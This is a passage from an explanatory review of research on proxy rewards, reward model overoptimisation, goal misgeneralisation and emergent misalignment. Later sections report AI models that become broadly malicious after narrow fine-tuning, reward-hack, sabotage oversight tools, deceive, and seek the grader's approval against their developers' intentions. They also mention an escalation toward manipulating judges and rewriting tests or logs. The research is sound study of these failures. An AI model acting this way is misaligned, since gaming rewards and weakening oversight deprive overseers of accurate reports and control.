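The true value can also rise and then fall without any unusual errors. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Since a policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action, they treat each policy as a point in a space of frequencies and each reward function as a direction in that space. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random.

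A walk across a field shows how pursuing a proxy harder can make things worse. Suppose the true objective is to get as far north as possible, while the proxy is metres north plus metres east. A walker starts in the middle of the field and heads north-east, 45 degrees away from the true objective, because the proxy rises fastest in that direction. Both scores improve until the walker meets a fence 2 metres north and 2 metres east of the start. The fence runs roughly east-south-east, losing 1 metre of north for every 2 metres of east. Following the fence still raises the proxy, so the walker continues to the corner of the field, 6 metres east and 0 metres north of the start. Along the fence, the proxy score rises from 4 to 6, while the true score falls from 2 back to 0.

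If the fence had run due north, the same walker with the same proxy would have followed it north and gained. The result therefore depends on the angle between the two rewards and on the limits of what is possible. If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts away from those limits, the first stretch always improves both rewards. Each time the path meets a new face, it changes direction, and the true reward risks declining. The path meets each successive face more nearly head-on, so decline becomes more likely as optimisation pressure increases. A smaller angle between the rewards makes decline less likely at every face.

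Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy harder lowers the true reward. They generated small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 squares a side and random networks of up to 512 states. For each world, they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of the resulting 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell.

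They describe the effect as common but not universal. The percentage includes falls of any size, and a random blend is not much like a proxy that a designer has chosen with care, so it is weak evidence about real projects. But the limits on what the agent could do were enough to cause the decline in these worlds, without the kind of noise or heavy tails that the earlier theorems require and without any errors in estimating the proxy.

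### The curves measured in language models

The best-known measurements in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Plotting true value against optimisation pressure requires knowing the true value at every step, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. The researchers therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train and check smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and recorded the gold score.

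They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other way was reinforcement learning. They measured distance from the starting model as d = √KL and found that these curves fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, half the distance at which the gain falls back to zero. The other curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1, about 37 percent of the distance at which its gain falls back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

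β shrank smoothly as the proxy models grew, so the gold score peaked higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model being trained made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, and did not improve the gold score available at a given KL divergence.

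If independent bell-curve noise had been the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a measure outside the range where it was reliable. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The reward models they tested seem to have light tails, so they suspect that the decline comes from a link between error and true value, with high-error answers having features that people dislike.

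### What later work has confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits some newer methods, which train a language model directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. The study used the language model GPT-4 to judge the answers, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the decline.

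Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model with normally distributed true values, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. A team that allows more divergence than about log M gains nothing further and risks a decline, and data becomes very expensive as a remedy. When data is the limit, doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, which takes a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

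Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained between 95 and 99 percent of the variation in peak gold score. Plain log M did almost as well, and for the smallest proxies the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root specifically. The experiment also used only methods that select or reweight answers from a fixed model, so the rule remains untested for models trained against the proxy.

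In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained the story-writing model itself. Their proxy judges were language models that compared two short stories and picked the better one, and their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit readers' votes. Larger proxy judges generally produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before deciding, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a writer trained with a judge that had no special training had reached 542.

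Raychev and colleagues' results complicate Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the trained model hardly matters. Under the reasoning judges, the gold rating peaked at about step 130 of training for a writer with 8 billion parameters, at about step 320 for one with 4 billion, and at about step 460, near the end of the run, for the smaller writers. A more capable model may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. The two studies don't directly conflict, because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training steps. Under judges that gave only a verdict, larger writers reached higher gold ratings and showed no such early peak. In a separate set of runs, the weakest penalty for moving away from the starting model gave the highest gold rating.

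Raychev and colleagues also found that accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicts how well a judge withstands optimisation. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on stories by human authors, yet the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. During one judge's training, an earlier version with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better writer than a later version with 82.3 percent. A test on existing stories does not cover the stories that a writer will produce after hundreds of steps of training against the judge.

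The gold judge has the same limitation. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger model compare the two sets of writers, it chose those trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. When the gold rating peaked in one verdict-only run, 94 percent of the stories began with the same line.

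## What goal does a trained system pursue outside its training data?

Most of the proxies so far were scores that someone had written down or fitted to data. Training adds another gap, because it rewards behaviour, and several goals can lead to the same behaviour on every training example. A system can therefore learn the wrong goal even if the designers' reward is exactly right, as with the cleaning robot that may have learned to head for the bedroom instead of the laundry basket.

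### Two goals that fit the same training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this problem as "goal-environment ambiguity" in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between the developers' training objective R and another objective R′ if, under every training distribution, R and R′ have exactly the same optimal policies.

One example is an AI system that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect while a human engineer grades its labels. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes on the training code. A system that reports whether the code is correct will then give the same answers, and earn the same rewards, as a system that predicts what the engineer would say. They differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot, and the training data contains no such code.

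Friedl and colleagues define an agent as goal-misgeneralising if it is optimal for an objective R on the training distributions, but on new ones is optimal for some other objective R′ and does very badly on R. They prove that this can happen whenever the training environment is ambiguous between R and an objective that diverges widely from it elsewhere, and the training method could output any agent that is optimal in training.

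The second condition limits what the proof shows. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, a tendency known as inductive bias, and this bias might favour the intended goal. The proof therefore shows that correct feedback alone can't guarantee that a system learns the intended goal, but not how likely failure is. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, because the system must then imitate the engineer, including those mistakes, to get the best possible score.

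### Losing the skill and losing the goal

A system that does badly in a new situation may have lost its competence, or it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show the difference in *Goal Misgeneralization* with an agent that moves through a simulated 3D world full of obstacles. The agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from one episode to the next. In training, it was often accompanied by a bot that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow the bot.

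When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of capability. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the bot from one penalty to the next. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the negative rewards.

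Making this distinction formally is harder. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) test whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule for moving. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it reliably walked to where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds.

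Shah and colleagues use a looser test that applies to any learning system. A system meets it if it can do the intended task in the new setting with a little tuning or prompting, but without that help behaves in a way that fits some other goal. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to produce this failure. One used CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier, in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

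An agent that runs past a coin sometimes touches it by accident, so success rates in this test are easy to misread. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, and the difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for it far more often, and further variety improved the result again. But a few exceptions do not always stop agents from pursuing a proxy. In a maze game, agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers retrained agents with the cheese scattered over a region around the corner, the agents still relied on location until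 the region was quite large, perhaps because heading for the corner first was only a small detour.

In a second maze game, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training had never required it to separate colour from shape.

In another game, an agent learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, although they were only a means to its reward. It earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

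Shah and colleagues found that a system can also create the new situation itself. In one of their grid games, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Some agents trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. When these agents ran for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained for the full 200 steps.

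A tree-chopping agent in the same study learned continuously, with no separate test phase. Trees grew back faster when more of them were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward, so its experience fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". As it became more skilled, it changed its own environment. It usually felled every tree, then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent had no chance to correct the mistake.

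The effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknown variables. The model was supposed to ask the user for each unknown and then calculate. It handled one or three unknowns, but it asked "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers designed many of these cases to fail, so the cases don't show how common the failure is. The worry for systems with a wider domain is that something constant during training will later change. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants when she would rather make a video call. Training both with and without a pandemic would have fixed this, but the developers would have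 had to think of that variation.

### A disputed word

Goal misgeneralisation and a badly specified reward can look alike in a system's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues distinguish them by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. The boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners scored very well, which means its reward was badly specified. The agent that ran past the coin had learned the wrong goal despite a correct reward, since its behaviour scored poorly on that reward.

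This test requires knowing what the reward would have been, which is difficult when it comes from human ratings. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative from innocuous questions and did the same for a harmful one. But labellers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings of such answers were noisy.

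Some alignment researchers object to the word "misgeneralisation" because it suggests that there was a natural, correct way to extend the training data and that the system strayed from it. For example, evolution selected human ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people now use contraception. On this view, a concept of reproductive fitness never guided people, so they did not extend it wrongly.

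The critics also fear that the word obscures the difference between two problems with different remedies. One system might pursue one coherent but mistaken idea of happiness, which its designers would need to correct. Another might have a jumble of drives that happened to balance in training, and its designers would first need to get it to care about one thing. Defenders of the word answer that it only describes behaviour that is wrong relative to what the programmer intended, much as people say that their software "did the wrong thing".

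The defenders' reading is enough for the experiments. Choosing the yellow gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and nothing in the maze shows whether they did. But the critics' point about jumbled goals has some experimental support. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor steered the agent straight through it all 114 times the agent reached it. The two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so "the agent's goal" summarises its behaviour and may not match anything inside it.

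### Predicting preferences from training

These early experiments showed that a learned goal can differ from the intended one, but gave little help in predicting which goal a system would learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict it from an agent's training history. They trained 12 agents to reach a target object in small mazes, one agent for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then retrained copies of each agent on each of eight red or black targets, for a total of 108 agents.

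They tested every agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 episodes. The pairs included a colour and two shapes that no agent had had as a target. Since the agents had only learned to reach one object at a time, their choices between two could have been erratic.

The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted one score per object, like a chess player's rating, to three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice 89.7 percent of the time. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object in the maze. One score per object can predict well only if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also tends to prefer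 A to C.

Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The earlier maze showed the reverse, a preference for yellow gems over red lines. The new study also had exceptions. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. An agent's preference seems to depend on how its particular network processes particular shapes and colours, so shape may not matter more than colour in other settings.

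Early goals also persisted after later training. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still had a strong preference for blue things and diamonds compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two targets shared a feature, the later training strengthened the preference for that feature, and the preference for the new feature grew much less than usual. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond mainly strengthened the preference for red.

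Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training changes them. An object with features φ has the value v = φ · Sw, where S is a table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others. The predicted chance that the agent goes for the object, if the only alternative is reaching nothing, is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training raises the target's value towards a ceiling, 1/τ, where τ reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their targets. If a stage of training runs to completion with no distracting object, the result is

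w(new) = w(old) + [(1/τ − φ · Sw(old)) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

In words, each stage adds just enough value to bring the target up to the ceiling and shares it among the target's features.

Suppose for simplicity that all features start at zero, learn equally fast and do not affect one another, and that an object's total value cannot exceed 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross then already has a value of 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 0.5 each to red and cross. The agent ends with 1.5 for red, 1 for diamond and 0.5 for cross. It keeps its old preference for diamonds, and it gives cross half the value it would have if it had trained only on the red cross.

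The full model used the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. Its average error, measured as the KL divergence between the observed and predicted choices, was 0.15. Treating every outcome as equally likely gave 0.37, and the best possible fit with a separate score for every agent and object gave 0.09. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training still predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance. Considering only the last stage raised the error to 0.20, which suggests that an agent's earlier training mattered a good deal. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference on average (0.153 against 0.151).

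Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one random starting point per agent. Their method also benefits from having a full list of the colours and shapes that were combined to make every object. Nobody has such a list of the features that might matter to an agent handling a company's email.

### Training on the cases that tell goals apart

Another approach is to change the training so that pursuing the wrong goal is no longer rewarded. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) first explains why ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose a mouse should find cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99 percent of training levels, and its total reward per level is between 0 and 1. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that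 stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best can therefore end with the mouse still running to the corner wherever the cheese is.

Minimax regret training uses an adversary that chooses the levels. An agent's regret in a level is

regret = the best achievable score in that level − the agent's score.

The adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, regret is high on levels where the cheese is far from the corner, so the mouse gets more of those levels until running to the corner no longer scores well. An adversary that searched for low scores instead could choose mazes where walls seal off the cheese, which would teach the mouse nothing. Even the best agent scores zero in those mazes, so regret is zero and an adversary searching for high regret has no reason to pick them.

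Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest attainable, its average true reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels from the same space. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level, but it doesn't require anyone to know what the proxy is.

They tested the idea on three maze tasks. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner; in the second, it was usually on a dish; in the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. With ordinary training, agents generalised correctly only when at least about 10 percent of levels distinguished the proxy from the true goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 percent in the dish task. The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 percent. The strongest method edited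 levels and calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. It performed well in all three tasks at every nonzero proportion they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

Regret can be computed exactly in small mazes, but in practice a training program has to estimate the best achievable score, for instance from the highest score the agent has reached in that level. This worked badly in the key task, apparently because agents seldom reached high scores in the levels with few chests, so the regret there looked smaller than it was. With estimated regret, the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. An adversary that only replays levels it has seen also can't use a kind of level that never comes up, but one with suitable editing tools succeeded even when the original levels contained no revealing cases.

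The method also requires that developers can train the agent in the revealing situations and that the reward is correct there, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. The second requirement is hard to meet, because a reward written with ordinary cases in mind is most likely to be wrong in strange ones. Minimax regret would then train the agent thoroughly on the mistake. The guarantee covers only the levels that the developers can generate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries, which could widen the search, but developers would still need a reliable reward for the levels it found.

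### How much carries over to language models?

A maze agent starts as a random network, with no information about what its designers want. A large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about human intentions before anyone trains it as an assistant, which might make the intended goal easier to learn than a crude proxy like "go right". Toy agents are therefore poor evidence about which proxies a language model is likely to learn. But its training data can still be consistent with more than one goal, because that ambiguity doesn't depend on the kind of network.

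Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) produced an example of this in language models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two models on different documents about the values each was meant to have, then trained both on the same chats, which expressed preferences about cheese. One model's documents had attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to pro-American values. Each model then applied the value from its own documents more widely. As with the maze agents, what the models learned first affected what they learned from the same later training.

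The effects of early training don't always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained on reasoning. The effect also did not extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. This is compatible with the result from Li and colleagues, who used documents to shape how a model interpreted ambiguous later training, whereas OpenAI tested whether the documents' own effect lasted through later training.

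Some evidence also suggests that the spread of a behaviour in language models is predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one subject, such as medicine, and counted unsafe answers in others, such as home repairs. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. They also tested flattery. After a transformation based on the bell curve, the rate of the behaviour in the second subject rose with the rate in the first along nearly the same straight line for all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Training only the last three layers of the network made the line for unsafe advice less steep, so less of the behaviour spread.

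When a model was left out of the fit, the line predicted its rate of flattery well, with a median R² of 0.94 (1 would be perfect), and its rate of unsafe advice less well, at 0.67. But the line predicts how often a known behaviour will appear, which is easier than predicting which of several goals a model has learned. Mukherjee and colleagues also had to test some models in the second subject before they could draw the line, so developers cannot use the method to predict behaviour in a situation that nobody has thought to test.

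## What have experiments shown as models become more capable and their tasks longer?

By 2022 researchers had collected many cases like the boat that circled the lagoon. Most involved one agent and one flawed reward, so they couldn't show whether a more capable agent would have exploited the same flaw more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by keeping a flawed reward fixed while varying the agent.

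### Larger networks on a slip road

The study tested nine proxies in four simulated worlds: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for instance by penalising lane changes too little. Others used a different measure, such as average speed instead of average journey time. One measured speed only near a junction.

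Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's network, multiplying its parameter count by 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell sharply at a particular size.

In the clearest example, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. An agent controlled some of the cars and was rewarded for the average speed of all of them. Smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. This raised the average speed because cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join. However, average journey time, which was what the designers cared about, got much worse because some passengers never arrived.

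Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Letting the traffic agent make finer adjustments left the proxy score about the same and lowered the true one. Giving the COVID agent more test results had the same effect, though a slight one. In Riverraid, longer training improved both scores at first and then lowered the true one.

The sudden drops matter for safety testing because they were hard to predict from the smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing each network's actions with those of a smaller network that people had already checked. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so random guessing would score 50 percent. The best detector for the COVID case scored 88 percent there but only 57 percent in one of the traffic cases. Every detector they tried scored below 60 percent in at least one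 case.

Whether some of these results count as failures depends on what one takes to be the true objective. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which is what they were rewarded for. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took the point of view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits saved. The larger COVID networks kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by imposing restrictions early. Their true reward fell because it included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a reason to. A health department might well prefer the larger network in both cases.

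Greater capability also helped in one case. Agents rewarded for surviving in Riverraid while shooting as little as possible flew better as their networks grew, and they scored more of the game's own points. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. Because the researchers chose the nine proxies, the five failures can't be used to estimate how often real projects would fail. But the experiment shows that the same flaw in a reward can be harmless with a weak agent and serious with a stronger one.

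### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Pan and colleagues tested their agents on the tasks the agents had been trained for, but emergent misalignment spreads from one narrow task to others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, in work later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

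In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power did not count by itself.

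Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers in any of the tested subjects made it broadly misaligned. When a copy trained on bad advice about cars was asked for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers in the same subjects did not become misaligned, so neither the subject nor fine-tuning alone caused the misalignment.

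The loss of safety training during fine-tuning can't be the main explanation for the misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It scored 7 percent on the misalignment test before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow topics, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

A model that copies thousands of bad answers might also pick up the character of whatever wrote them. To test whether misalignment can arise without such copying, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a numerical score for each answer, yet it still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy persona".

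The researchers then looked for this identity inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million components, they picked the 1,000 whose activity grew most after training on bad answers, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. One of the ten corresponded to a toxic character. Adding this component to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity made them behave better.

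This suggests why the effects of such narrow training spread. Several changes to a model could produce the thousands of bad answers about cars it was trained on. It could learn to give bad advice about cars, or to be the kind of character who gives bad advice. The second may be easier to learn, because the model's original training data contained many such characters and the model already has a component for them. The training of toy maze agents left a similar ambiguity between colour and shape, but a language model has far richer concepts that could fit its training.

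Good behaviour also generalises. After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on 200 examples of harmless answers completely suppressed its misalignment. Broad misalignment was also weaker in more natural conditions. When people had written the training answers, it appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When the training data mixed right and wrong answers, the misalignment depended on the share of wrong ones.

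### Does learning to cheat spread in the same way?

Developers can easily reward cheating by accident. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training scenarios with exploitable weaknesses. As the models improved, they consistently learned to exploit these weaknesses without being told to.

Wang and colleagues also examined models that had learned reward hacking on real coding tasks. These models showed no broad misalignment on the 44 prompts of the main test, but on other measures they were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

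Anthropic found a similar split in a study published in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, a model that had learned to reward-hack also produced a weakened version of a tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it stayed misaligned when it was programming. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed worked better. It still hacked, but the hacking led to less misbehaviour of other kinds. That fits the explanation in terms of character, since a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to break rules.

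Both studies are evidence against relying on a chat test to check an agent that writes software. Neither establishes what the cheating models had learned to pursue, but they may have learned to pursue the reward process itself. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as the behaviour of a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This includes models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want approval in order to protect some other goal. In training, a reward-seeking model can look just like a model with the intended goal. The code-labelling system presents the same problem, since it might be predicting the engineer's verdict instead of judging the code.

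OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models saved during training reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training goes on, producing models that may act against their developers' intentions if they think it will earn more reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* predicts that exploits will escalate from padding answers to faking reasoning, then to manipulating the judge, and finally to rewriting tests or logs. This order is a hypothesis about how many separate findings fit together, and no single experiment has followed a model through all four stages.

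### Consistent errors and random ones

A reward-seeking model fails consistently, because it has a wrong aim. A model may also fail because it is erratic and pursues no aim for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models grow and tasks get longer. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

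Suppose two assistants are each supposed to order 10 boxes of paper. The first always orders 12, while the second orders 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first assistant's error is all bias, because it always orders two too many. The second orders 10 on average, so its error is all variance. The share of the error that comes from variance, which Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence, is 0 for the first assistant and 1 for the second.

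The researchers measured this by asking the same model the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about an AI's own attitudes, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time.

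Across all these tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this, but the pattern also held across a model's attempts at a single science question or software repair. When Hägele and colleagues split these attempts into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

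Longer reasoning may be more a symptom of incoherence than a cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps models tend to reason for longer when they have already gone wrong, and a larger budget means they can go back and correct their mistakes.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, they became less consistent or stayed about the same, although this trend was noisy.

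Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from a separate experiment, in which they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, meaning that the larger networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

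The study is much weaker evidence about long-term goals. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious flaw in the training objective. They divide bias into a model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the designers intended. They worry that if the objective is poor, the second part will come to dominate, because greater capability removes the other sources of error but not this one. This is the usual worry about proxies, which is why they say their results make research on reward hacking more important.

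The measure is also a share of total error, so it can rise even when the amount of variance falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.20 is variance, and a large model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. Incoherence is 50 percent for the small model and 80 percent for the large one, even though the large model is less erratic.

Rare misbehaviour poses a further problem. Suppose an agent deliberately sabotages 5 percent of its tasks, always for the same purpose. If sabotage is scored as 1 and honest work as 0, the average squared error is 0.05 and the squared bias is 0.05², or 0.0025. The remaining 95 percent of the error counts as variance, so the agent would look almost entirely incoherent despite its fixed purpose. Hägele and colleagues used squared errors of this kind for the software repairs, so high incoherence there is compatible with a stable goal that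 an agent acts on only occasionally.

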